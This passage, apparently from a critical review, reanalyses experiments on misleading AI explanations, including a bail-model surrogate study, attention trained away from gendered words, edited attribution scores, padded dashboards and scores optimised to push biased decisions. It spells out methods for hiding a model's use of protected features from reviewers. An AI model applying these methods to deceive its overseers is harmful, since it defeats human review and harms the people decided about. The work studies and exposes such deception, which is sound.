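Lakkaraju and Bastani give percentages without the size of each group, and they report no significance tests for the differences in trust. But because there were only 41 students, 9.1%, 10% and 70% must be 1 of 11, 1 of 10 and 7 of 10. That leaves at most ten students for the last group, and no count out of ten gives its 88%. The figure could be 7 of 8 (87.5%), or 8 of 9 (88.9%) if the decimal was dropped instead of rounded.

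Lakkaraju and Bastani's headline figure is that students were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the misleading surrogate. This implies that 8 of the 9 students who saw it trusted the model, compared with 1 of 11 in the comparison group, which gives a ratio of 9.78. A count of 7 of 8 would give 9.6. With 8 of 9, the four groups add up to 40, so one of the 41 students is unaccounted for. All the counts below are inferred in this way.

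The "9.8 times" figure is imprecise because only 1 of the 11 students who saw the model said yes. If one more had, the figure would have been 4.9. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 64. The difference between 1 of 11 and 8 of 9 is a better summary, and it is large enough to be meaningful even with so few students.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, shows how well. These two groups together contain 20 students, of whom 9 said yes. Suppose the version they saw made no difference. Then the nine who said yes are a random draw from the 20, and there are 167,960 possible draws. In 99 of them exactly one yes falls in the group of 11, as happened here, and in one draw none does. There are also 55 draws at the opposite extreme, with all nine in the group of 11. The chance of a split at least as improbable as the real one is therefore

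$$p=\frac{99+1+55}{167{,}960}\approx 0.0009 .$$

The unaccounted-for student makes little difference. Adding that person to either group, with whichever answer shrinks the gap, raises $p$ only to about 0.002.

In this comparison, the surrogate both hides race and gender and adds the desired features. Comparing the other pairs of groups separates these two changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Trust | p |
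|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender left out | desired features present | 1 of 10 → 8 of 9 | 0.001 |
| Race and gender left out | desired features absent | 1 of 11 → 7 of 10 | 0.008 |
| Desired features added | race and gender absent | 7 of 10 → 8 of 9 | 0.58 |
| Desired features added | race and gender present | 1 of 11 → 1 of 10 | 1.0 |

Leaving out race and gender had a large effect on trust whether or not the desired features were included. Adding the desired features had no detectable effect, with or without race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that trust rose from 70% to 88% most likely because the surrogate used past jail terms and failures to appear. But three students said no in one group and one said no in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that unusual more than half the time.

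The study was too small to show whether desired features have an effect. Its data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 50. Reliably detecting a true rise from 70% to 89% would require around 80 students in each group, and this study had nine or ten.

#### What this does to the theory

The user in the theorems also insists on the desired features, so the theory predicts that students will reject the explanation with none of the four features. However, 7 out of 10 approved it. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that their user studies show the predictions are good estimates, which is true for three of the four versions.

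A simpler rule, that a student says no whenever race or gender appears and yes otherwise, correctly predicts the answers of 34 of the 40 students. The full rule, which also requires the desired features, gets 30 right. Both rules were compared on the same few people, so this isn't strong evidence for the simpler one. If it holds up, misleading a reviewer is easier than the theory implies, because the developer only has to leave out race and gender and doesn't need to know what reviewers hope to see.

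### No clean model for comparison

Every student in the experiment judged the same biased model, so the study doesn't show how often students would wrongly reject a good model that ignored race and gender, or whether they would approve one if they saw its rules. Perhaps some students who saw the real rules rejected them for their crude use of rent and college, and would have done so even if the rules hadn't mentioned race.

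This doesn't undermine the main finding, which depends on the model staying the same. Whatever the right verdict on the model was, groups that approved it at rates of 10% and 88% can't both have been mostly right. Different students saw different versions, so no student is on record as approving the surrogate and rejecting the model. But if random assignment made the groups alike, only about 9% of the students who judged the surrogate would have approved the model on seeing its rules. Since 88% did approve, the surrogate must have misled about 80% of the group, though this figure is rough because the group had only nine people.

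The bail study reversed Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust by changing the explanation and keeping the model the same. Adding a clean model with the same surrogate and about the same fidelity would have told us little, because the students could not have distinguished it from the biased one. A clean model whose explanation mentions race would be more informative, because it would show how often reviewers reject a good model for that reason.

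### Students who had already voted

The students had already marked the features that a bail model should leave out, so race and gender were probably on their minds when they later read a set of rules. Those who found these features in the rules would have been quicker to say they didn't trust the model, and those who didn't may have felt that it had passed the check they cared about. Both effects would make the gap between the groups wider than it would be among reviewers who hadn't been asked about features first. The experimenters also fitted the model and the surrogates to these students' objections. A company would have to guess what its reviewers object to, although race and gender are easy to guess.

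Some evidence suggests that people attend to the named feature even when nobody has mentioned fairness. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues had people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. The model used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's university for others, with a women's college serving as a proxy for gender. The experimenters did not mention fairness until participants had worked through ten applicants. By then, explanations had helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university.

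This supports the idea that people look for a prohibited feature by name and miss its proxies. It differs from the bail experiment because the model that Goyal and colleagues built for the second group did use the university. People didn't see what was wrong even though the explanation showed that the model used this feature.

### One model and one question

The students had to decide from the explanation alone and could only say yes or no. A county official could ask for error rates by race or a trial period, or put off the decision until they had more information. The students' answers also had no real consequences. So 88% is an estimate of how often people approve a model when they see only an explanation. It doesn't show how often real models would pass a review that also looks at other evidence.

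The model was also easy to reject because its first condition is the defendant's race. If a model used race in only one minor rule out of twenty, more than 9.1% of students might approve it with full knowledge, and a surrogate that hid the rule would then mislead fewer people. The effect may therefore be smaller for models that use race less blatantly. But a blatant use of race is arguably harder to hide than a minor one, so misleading explanations seem likely to increase trust in subtler models too.

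Having just one example of each version creates another problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani fitted each explanation separately, so the explanations may differ in length or other features, and only the last of the three is published. Some students may therefore have reacted to something other than the four chosen features. This is less likely to explain the main result, because leaving out race and gender raised trust in both comparisons, and the students' own reasons reportedly pointed to that omission.

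### Students instead of judges

Law students are convenient substitutes for judges in experiments, but they don't always decide cases as judges do. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) ran the same legal reasoning experiment with 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. They varied the law and how much sympathy the case invited. Of these two factors, only sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, and only the law influenced the students'. The two groups also viewed different documents and gave different written reasons.

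In a later review, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) conclude that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, plausibly carry over to real judging. They base this partly on evidence that lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. Approving a bail model is only partly such a task. Whether a court may rely on race is a legal question, but legal training doesn't obviously prepare anyone to notice what a list of rules leaves out.

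The 88% figure therefore can't be read as the share of judges who would approve this model. Judges might approve it less often because they distrust algorithms, or more often out of habit. But they could not recover the missing information from the surrogate either, so better-qualified participants might change the approval rate without making the verdict depend on how the model actually works.

Real judges may also handle an explanation in ways that one would not expect from a study of students. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting US state judges to think aloud while deciding invented pretrial cases. The judges all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that predicts failure to appear and new arrests. After a first decision, each judge saw a counterfactual explanation, which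 describes a small change to the defendant's record, such as one fewer prior conviction, that would have altered the tool's recommendation.

At first the judges, who averaged 16 years on the bench, took these changes for new facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they felt bound to decide on the actual person. Coaching on what the explanations could reveal about the tool made no difference. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was the cause, since it teaches judges to ask "what if" about the defendant and not about a model.

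A judge who ignores an explanation can't be misled by it, but doesn't learn anything from it either. The study covered single cases and a tool the judges already knew, so it doesn't show how they would act if asked to approve a new model. An official told to read an explanation before signing can hardly ignore it.

### No replication so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the bail experiment or a critique devoted to it. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* argues that findings about explanations that hold only for a small group may fail the other people a system affects. That concern applies to the bail experiment, which tested forty students from one profession. Its result for omission is hard to attribute to chance, but statistical significance doesn't show whether other kinds of reviewers would respond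 the same way.

The most similar recent experiment is in Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. They asked 83 online participants to judge eight candidates using its predictions. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics, profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. The information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

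The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It also gave the model an average trust score of 25.3, versus 16.8 in the group that saw the least. No participant worked out what the model was doing, and only three came close.

The study by Correll and colleagues is independent evidence that an explanation can win unwarranted trust without containing a false statement. It can't confirm the drop to 9.1%, because it never showed anyone the model's actual rule. It slightly supports the effect that the bail study was too small to detect. Its charts displayed grades and test scores, which a reader would expect a sensible model to use, and participants who saw them followed the model more often. But those participants were also shown the similar candidates, so the charts' separate effect is unknown, and the trust scores of the second and third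 groups did not differ significantly.

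## Other experiments in which people judged a model with a hidden bias

The bail surrogate was a list of rules, but reviewers also get explanations in other forms, such as highlighted words and dashboards. Researchers have tested several of these forms on models in which they deliberately planted a bias to see whether people would notice it. In most of these experiments, the researchers didn't ask people whether to deploy the model, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the law students' approval rates.

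### Highlights moved off gendered words

Many language models have an attention mechanism. It gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the model computes its output from the weighted sum of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the words. Developers often highlight words according to these weights, on the theory that the words with the most weight mattered most. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give chosen words little weight while still using them.

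The models had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers planted the bias by removing 90% of the biographies of female surgeons and of male physicians who weren't surgeons, so that gender strongly predicted who was a surgeon. A network trained on the remaining biographies put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words such as "Ms." and "he", though these were only 6.5% of the text.

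Pruthi and colleagues then trained the network again with a penalty for attention to those words. If $I$ is the set of gendered words and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on word $i$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathcal{L}-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A biography with half its attention on gendered words incurs a penalty of about 0.69λ, and one with 1% incurs about 0.01λ. With λ at 0.1, attention to gendered words fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network trained on biographies without gendered words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised network was presumably still using them.

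It could do so because it reads the text in both directions before the attention step, and each word's vector picks up information from its neighbours. In "Ms. X practices medicine", the vector for "practices" can record that "Ms." came earlier, so attention to "practices" also gives the network information about gender. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on a simpler task, identifying a person's gender in texts where only the pronouns determined the right answer. When they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the trained network, it still got over 99% of cases right.

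A simpler network, which doesn't mix information between words, fell to about 50% in the same check. Its vectors for the pronouns had grown longer during training. The highlighting shows only a word's weight, but the word contributes its weight times its vector, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

Three graduate students who didn't know about the research then judged the highlights. They saw 50 biographies from each of three networks: the ordinary one, the penalised one and one whose attention the researchers had altered using another group's method. For each biography, the students answered whether gender had influenced the prediction. They said yes for 66% of the ordinary network's predictions and none of the other two networks'.

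The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured what drove each network's predictions. The averages were 3.00 for the ordinary network, 2.67 for the penalised one and 1.00 for the third, which often put all its attention on a single uninformative word. Despite giving the third network's highlights the lowest possible rating, the students marked none of its predictions as influenced by gender. The wording may be the reason, because the "no" option meant only that they had no reason to suspect an influence. The 0% therefore doesn't show that they believed the network ignored gender. In a sign-off review, though, a lack of suspicion may be enough for approval.

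Only three students took part, so the difference between their average ratings of 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student. They also agreed almost perfectly about which predictions gender had influenced, probably because each of them just checked whether a gendered word was dark. The 150 answers per network are therefore much weaker evidence than 150 independent judgments. It is also unclear whether 66% was right for the ordinary network, since many of its predictions might have been the same without the gendered words.

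A much larger experiment supports the idea that seeing gendered words makes people suspicious. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 online participants whether 14 biographies belonged to professors or teachers. One group saw highlights from a model that used gendered words, another saw highlights from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw no highlights. The highlights were accurate, and every group received the same 14 recommendations. Six were wrong, each following the stereotype by labelling a woman professor as a teacher or a man teacher as a professor.

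People who saw gendered highlights rated the model as less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related highlights, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the study. The extra overrides were no more accurate. Job-related highlights led people to accept more of the stereotyped errors, which widened the gap between men's and women's error rates. People used the highlighted words to decide how suspicious to be, but couldn't tell from them which recommendations were wrong.

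### Scores edited afterwards

Moving attention requires retraining the model. An easier method is to compute an honest explanation and then edit it. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) studies this method using Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method that uses slopes inside a neural network to score how strongly each word supports the output. The paper defines two kinds of edit. Omission sets the scores of chosen words, such as all words about gender, to zero. Noise multiplies every score by a random factor between $1-k$ and $1+k$, which a company might do to stop competitors from reconstructing its model.

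They also define two measures of faithfulness, and neither is the same as the fidelity of a surrogate. Decision fidelity is about whether someone could work out the model's output from the explanation. Let $H^D(X)$ be the scores shown for input $X$, let $Y$ be the model's output, and let $g$ be a second classifier that tries to recover $Y$. Then

$$f_D(X)=-\ell\big(g(X,H^D(X)),Y\big),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 if $g$ is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the best value is 0. Explanation fidelity compares the scores shown with the honest ones, $H^*(X)$:

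$$f_O(X)=1-\frac{\lVert H^*(X)-H^D(X)\rVert}{\lVert H^*(X)\rVert}.$$

Suppose a hiring model's honest scores are 4 for "experienced" and 3 for "he" (invented numbers), which have a combined length of $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$. Deleting the score for "he" moves the explanation by 3, so explanation fidelity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Decision fidelity can stay at its maximum, because "experienced" alone may be enough to infer that the model recommended the candidate. Low explanation fidelity doesn't prove deception, since doubling both scores would reduce it to 0 without changing the relative importance of the two words.

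Both measures have practical problems. The classifier $g$ sees the input as well as the explanation, so it may recover the output without using the explanation. Schneider and colleagues found this problem in one of their detectors, which sometimes relied on the text and ignored the scores. Explanation fidelity requires the honest scores, and a reviewer who gets only the developer's version doesn't have them. It also depends on the reference method being correct, and Grad-CAM can be wrong about a model.

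#### What the participants saw

The paper defines omission and noise, but its participants saw neither. Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the 140 who hadn't rushed or given the same answer every time. Each read 25 film reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative. The experimenters randomly reported either the network's real classification or the opposite one, and highlighted words that supported whichever one they reported.

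People rated whether the classification was correct on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for the real classifications and 3.58 for the reversed ones, a statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny difference. The network classifies 87% of reviews correctly, so reversing its classifications would make most of them wrong, and anyone who read the review could have checked.

The main weakness is that no group saw the classifications without highlights. People may have accepted the reversed ones because the highlighted words persuaded them, or because they didn't read the reviews carefully. The experimenters counted people as rushing only if they spent less than five seconds per question, which is a lenient standard for a film review. The result is compatible with the bail finding but doesn't show whether people notice a missing score.

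#### When someone can expose an omission

Schneider and colleagues prove a theorem about this. Let $V$ be the set of feature values whose scores the deceiver always sets to zero. Someone can detect the omission if there are two inputs that

- differ in only one feature,
- have values from $V$ for that feature, and
- get different outputs from the model.

Two job applications might differ in only one word, with "he" in one and "she" in the other. If the model's outputs differ, that word must have made the difference, so its score of zero is false. The same argument works for changing several omitted words at once, which most real texts would require.

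This is the reasoning behind Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs, and it has the same practical limit, because a collection of real applications may not contain any such pair. A reviewer may therefore need permission to write and submit one. Finding a pair also doesn't prove that anyone edited the scores, because even an unedited attribution based on slopes would miss gender in the networks that Dimanov and colleagues retrained. And if the model uses a proxy for gender, swapping "he" for "she" may not change its output.

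Consistency checks can't catch some misleading explanations. If a model reverses the label on every film review, calling positive ones negative and vice versa, and explains the reversed labels, it behaves exactly like a model that was trained on reversed data and explains its labels accurately. Only someone who knows what a positive review looks like can detect the reversal.

Only software, not people, was tested on the omission and noise edits. Detectors trained on labelled examples of honest and edited explanations rarely exceeded 60% accuracy for very slight edits, where guessing would give 50%, but passed 90% once the edits were large enough. Another method, which needed no labelled examples, trained 35 networks to imitate the reported outputs, computed honest explanations of those networks, and checked whether the suspect explanations were outliers by comparison. This reliably caught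 even small omissions, and it worked better the more the networks resembled one another. In theory, deleting a few important words is easier to detect than deleting many unimportant ones, which is encouraging because a developer would mostly want to hide a feature that matters.

### True but irrelevant detail

Correll and colleagues showed groups of 28, 27 and 28 people dashboards for a bar exam model that fails every Black man and passes everyone else. The dashboards surrounded the model's predictions with accurate facts that didn't reveal this rule, without changing or removing anything in an existing explanation. The fullest dashboard raised agreement with the model by 13 percentage points, or about one more agreement per person over the eight candidates. People who saw it also went along with 89.3% of the model's mistakes, compared with 75.3% for the other two groups.

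Several details were true but misleading. One was the model's accuracy of 93.7%, which sounds high but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone passes. The dashboard also showed three similar past candidates with their real exam results. If it had shown the model's predictions for them, readers might have seen that the model predicts every Black man will fail, including the many who passed.

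The effect on perceived fairness was weaker than the effect on agreement. Participants rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 out of 7 with the barest dashboard and 4.8 with each of the other two (p = 0.035). Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. With four questions, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p below 0.0125, so even the result for race might be due to chance. The written comments were consistent with the ratings, though. Twelve of the 28 people with the barest dashboard mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups.

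A second group of participants judging a fair model could have shown whether the same charts raise trust in any model by a similar amount. If so, people were responding to the charts and learning nothing about the model, and their trust would be unwarranted for both models by Jacovi and Miller's test. The experiment can't confirm this because it used only one model. It also measured agreement on single candidates, and people who follow a model's predictions more often wouldn't necessarily approve it for general use.

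### Honest explanations of a faulty model

A reviewer may miss a planted fault even if nobody manipulates the explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some classifiers were normal, and others relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training images. Some signals were visible, such as a text tag or stripes, and another, a blurred background, was less obvious.

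Unlike the bail study, this experiment included a clean model for comparison. It also warned half the participants, roughly speaking, that the model might depend on such a signal. The median recommendations were:

| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
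| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, highlights and concept scores lowered the recommendation for the faulty model from 4 to 3, which means people were undecided rather than opposed to it. The influential training images gave people no basis for preferring the normal model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. But for this group, the warning also lowered the normal model's score by a point, so the gap between the two models stayed at one point. The warning seems to have made these people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart.

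Concept scores also measure only how strongly a network depends on concepts the user chooses in advance, so a text tag gets no score unless someone thinks to test for it. Medians on a five-point scale are crude and may hide differences between individual reviewers.

Highlights did somewhat better in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study on which this one based its design. The faulty model there relied on image backgrounds, and the median recommendation was 2 with two highlighting methods and 3 with a third, though some people still recommended the model. In the wolf and husky experiment, too, fewer students trusted the classifier after seeing that it had used the snow. An honest explanation can help when it makes the fault obvious, but in these tests it didn't reliably lead reviewers to reject the model.

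### Bias through a proxy

A proxy is harder to notice than a snowy background because a reader can see it in the explanation and still not know what it stands for. In a loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues with 350 online participants, explanations exposed a bias that worked through gender but not one that worked through women's colleges. The experimenters added gender and university to real loan records so that they could control how closely the two were related. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

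When the model used gender, seeing explanations lowered people's agreement that it was fair across genders by 0.89 points. When it used the university, explanations raised agreement by 0.11 points, which was not significant. Yet explanations made people's own decisions less fair in both cases. Their acceptance of women fell by 13 percentage points with the gender model and 7 with the university model. Some participants gave the university, a proxy for gender, as a reason for their decision, writing for example that a graduate of a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

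After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold in US anti-discrimination rules. Some participants with the university model also saw a chart of how strongly each college correlated with gender. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table gives the results for the university model. Parity is women's acceptance rate divided by men's, and the model alone had a parity of 0.67. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

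| Comparison | Change in fairness rating | Change in parity |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, nothing disclosed | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, no explanations | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, with explanations | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with none of them | −0.46* | +0.03 |

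Disclosing the correlation did help people recognise the bias. The clearest sign is how often they cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model. Among people who were given explanations, that measure rose by 0.22 if they learned about both the bias and the correlation, but by only 0.03 if they learned about the bias alone. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but didn't know how to find it in the charts.

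It is less certain that disclosing the correlation made decisions fairer. Parity improved by 0.16 with that disclosure and by 0.10 without it, and the difference could easily be chance. As the bottom row of the table shows, people who had explanations and both disclosures made decisions no fairer than people who had neither explanations nor disclosures, so the disclosures mostly repaired the harm that the explanations had done.

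Every participant received at least the disclosure about bias and had just answered questions about fairness, so some of the improvement may come from those questions or from practice. In a real review, someone would also have to know about the correlation and be willing to disclose it, and a developer who wants approval has little reason to do so.

No later experiment appears to have tested whether people notice a proxy. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a formal method for identifying which features act as unjustified proxies in a decision and demonstrates it with examples from German credit data. The method could supply the missing disclosure, but it requires background knowledge about how the features relate to the protected group, and the paper offers a proof of concept without testing the method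 with reviewers.

The closest recent experiment concerns disclosure in general. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a display of the AI's ethnic bias. With the display, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than their unaided ones, and marginally fairer than with the advice alone. But the experimenters had balanced the advice and generated the bias figures at random, so participants could not have been detecting a real bias. At most, the small gain over plain advice suggests that a prominent warning makes people decide more carefully, whether or not it is accurate.

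### Substitution, omission and padding

These experiments and the bail study involve three ways to mislead a reviewer. Substitution presents other features as the basis of the output, omission deletes the prohibited feature's score and leaves the other scores unchanged, and padding accompanies the output with accurate facts that are unrelated to how the model works.

| | Substitution | Omission | Padding |
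|---|---|---|---|
| Example | bail rules without race, attention moved to neighbouring words | zero scores for all gendered words | charts of a candidate's grades |
| What is false | the impression of which features matter | the zero scores | no individual statement |
| Tests on people | 41 law students, and three annotators in Pruthi and colleagues | none on its own | 83 online participants in Correll and colleagues |

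Substitution has the strongest evidence and is also the hardest to spot from the explanation alone. If a bail surrogate's rules can't include race, other rules must take its place to keep fidelity high. Attention weights must add up to one, so lowering one raises others. In both cases, hiding one feature makes others more prominent, and the explanation appears complete. Simple omission may leave a visible gap. If race supplied most of the score for "risky", the remaining scores may look too weak to justify the output, and decision fidelity may fall.

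Padding takes the least skill because it doesn't require retraining or a search for surrogate rules. Fact-checking wouldn't catch it, since the added information is accurate. Measuring fidelity wouldn't catch it either, because a chart of someone's grades doesn't predict the model's output and so has no fidelity to measure. Padding had a smaller measured effect than the bail surrogate, but the padding study measured agreement with single predictions and the bail study measured approval of a whole model, so the effect sizes don't show which method is more dangerous.

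If the model uses the prohibited feature directly, changing only that feature can expose all three. For example, changing only the race in a Black man's record would reverse the bar exam model's output, whatever the dashboard showed. The loan model that used the applicant's university would pass this test, because gender wasn't among its inputs. To find that bias, a reviewer would have to compare acceptance rates for men and women, or know which colleges admit only women and ask why the model marks their graduates down.

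## Explanations and the review of single decisions

Someone who reviews a single output usually has more evidence than someone who approves a whole model. A judge who gets a defendant's score also has the defendant's file, and a doctor who gets a computer's diagnosis also has the X-ray. They can form their own view and compare it with the model's. The law students who read the bail surrogate had no such evidence to compare it with. A bad explanation should therefore do less harm in a case-by-case review, if the reviewer uses the other evidence.

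Such a review can fail because the explanation lacks the information that would reveal the fault, as when a defendant's feature scores leave out race. It can also fail because the reviewer doesn't use information that is there, as when race has the highest score and the judge follows the recommendation anyway. Information is missing if even a reader who drew every valid conclusion from what is on the screen would accept the bad output. Otherwise, the reviewer failed to use what was shown. Training or a clearer layout may fix that failure, but only more evidence can fix missing information.

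### Scores chosen to change the decision

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) replaced a model's feature scores with scores chosen for their effect on the reader. They used records of people's past decisions to learn how to influence them.

Li and Yin first recruited 272 online participants for four tasks, such as judging from a short profile whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 15 decisions with the help of an AI model's recommendation and a set of feature scores. Li and Yin took the scores from LIME or SHAP and sometimes altered them at random to see how people reacted. They then trained a small neural network, the behaviour model, to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. That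 is modest, because if people follow the recommendation three times out of four, always predicting that they will follow it would be right 75% of the time.

Li and Yin then used the behaviour model to work backwards. For each case they picked a target decision and searched for the scores most likely to lead a person to it. Let $x$ be the case, $y^m$ the AI model's recommendation (1 for yes, −1 for no), $\hat y$ the target decision and $H$ the behaviour model's prediction. The search looks for new scores $e'$ that solve

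$$\min_{e'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(H(x,y^m,e'),\,\hat y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big)=y^m .$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the behaviour model predicts that the person will make the target decision. The condition keeps the total of the scores on the same side as the recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it.

Suppose the AI model recommends "over $50,000" for a woman, and her honest scores are +0.5 for education, +0.3 for occupation, +0.2 for working hours and −0.1 for age (the numbers here are illustrative). They add up to +0.9, which looks like strong support. Someone who wanted the reader to answer "no" could show +0.1, −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2 instead. The total of +0.1 still supports the recommendation but makes the decision look close.

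The condition is much weaker than a fidelity requirement, and the procedure as printed may not enforce it. Breaking the condition adds a penalty that jumps from 0 to 1. The search follows slopes, but the penalty is flat on either side of the jump, so it doesn't steer the search back toward meeting the condition.

The search also starts from random numbers and uses nothing from the AI model except its recommendation, so the finished scores contain no information about how the model reached it. The AI model need not be biased, because the aim was to make people's own decisions unfair.

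#### What happened to people's decisions

Li and Yin measured unfairness by subtracting one group's false positive rate from the other's, and doing the same with their false negative rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with a true answer of "no" whom participants label "yes". The false negative rate is the share of people with a true answer of "yes" whom participants label "no". A difference of zero means equal treatment by that measure. For example, if participants label 10% of low-earning women and 30% of low-earning men as high earners, the false positive rate difference is 10 − 30 = −20 percentage points. If they label 40% of high-earning women and 15% of high-earning men as low earners, the false negative rate difference is +25 points.

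In the main test, 310 new participants saw manipulated scores and 603 saw scores from SHAP or LIME. Everyone who judged a given case got the same recommendation. The last column shows where the manipulated scores made decisions less fair than both SHAP and LIME did.

| Question | AI model's accuracy | Behaviour model's accuracy | Answers the scores pushed for | Where unfairness rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
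| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 74% | yes for men, no for women | false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 79% | yes if Black, no if white | false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Does this text contain bias? | 79% | 65% | yes if it leans Democratic, no if Republican | false negatives (p < 0.01) |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 76% | yes if its target is white, no if Black | false positives, marginally (p < 0.1) |

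Two measures in each of four tasks gave eight tests. Three were significant at the 5% level, compared with the 0.4 expected by chance. The manipulation therefore probably worked, though no task showed a significant effect on both kinds of error. Li and Yin give significance levels in the text but show the sizes of the differences only in a chart. Each person's rates are also imprecise. Splitting 15 cases by group and true answer leaves an average of fewer than four per cell, so one changed answer can move a rate by 25 percentage points or more.

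Participants gave no sign of noticing anything odd. They rated the manipulated scores about as transparent, useful and understandable as the SHAP and LIME scores, and they trusted the AI model about as much. But each person saw only one kind of score, so they couldn't compare it with another. The survey also didn't ask whether the scores looked wrong, so it could have missed vague suspicions.

Li and Yin also used the method to help people, this time with the target set to the output of a statistical method that combines the AI model's recommendation with a person's unaided judgment. That output was generally more accurate than either alone. The new scores made people's decisions significantly more accurate in every task except the one about toxic text, where accuracy was already above 80%. People again rated the scores no differently from those of SHAP and LIME. A hospital or a court therefore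 couldn't tell from satisfaction ratings whether an explanation was improving decisions or making them less fair. The helpful scores were no more faithful to the AI model than the harmful ones, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

### A heat map that pointed outside the lungs

In a trial with hospital clinicians, the explanations did show the fault. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

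Each clinician judged two patients unaided, three with predictions from a standard AI model, and three with predictions from a model with a planted bias. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

One model was deliberately biased towards predicting pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes a heat map from this model. It highlights the bones, whose density indicates age, rather than the lungs, where pneumonia occurs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

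Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or removed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

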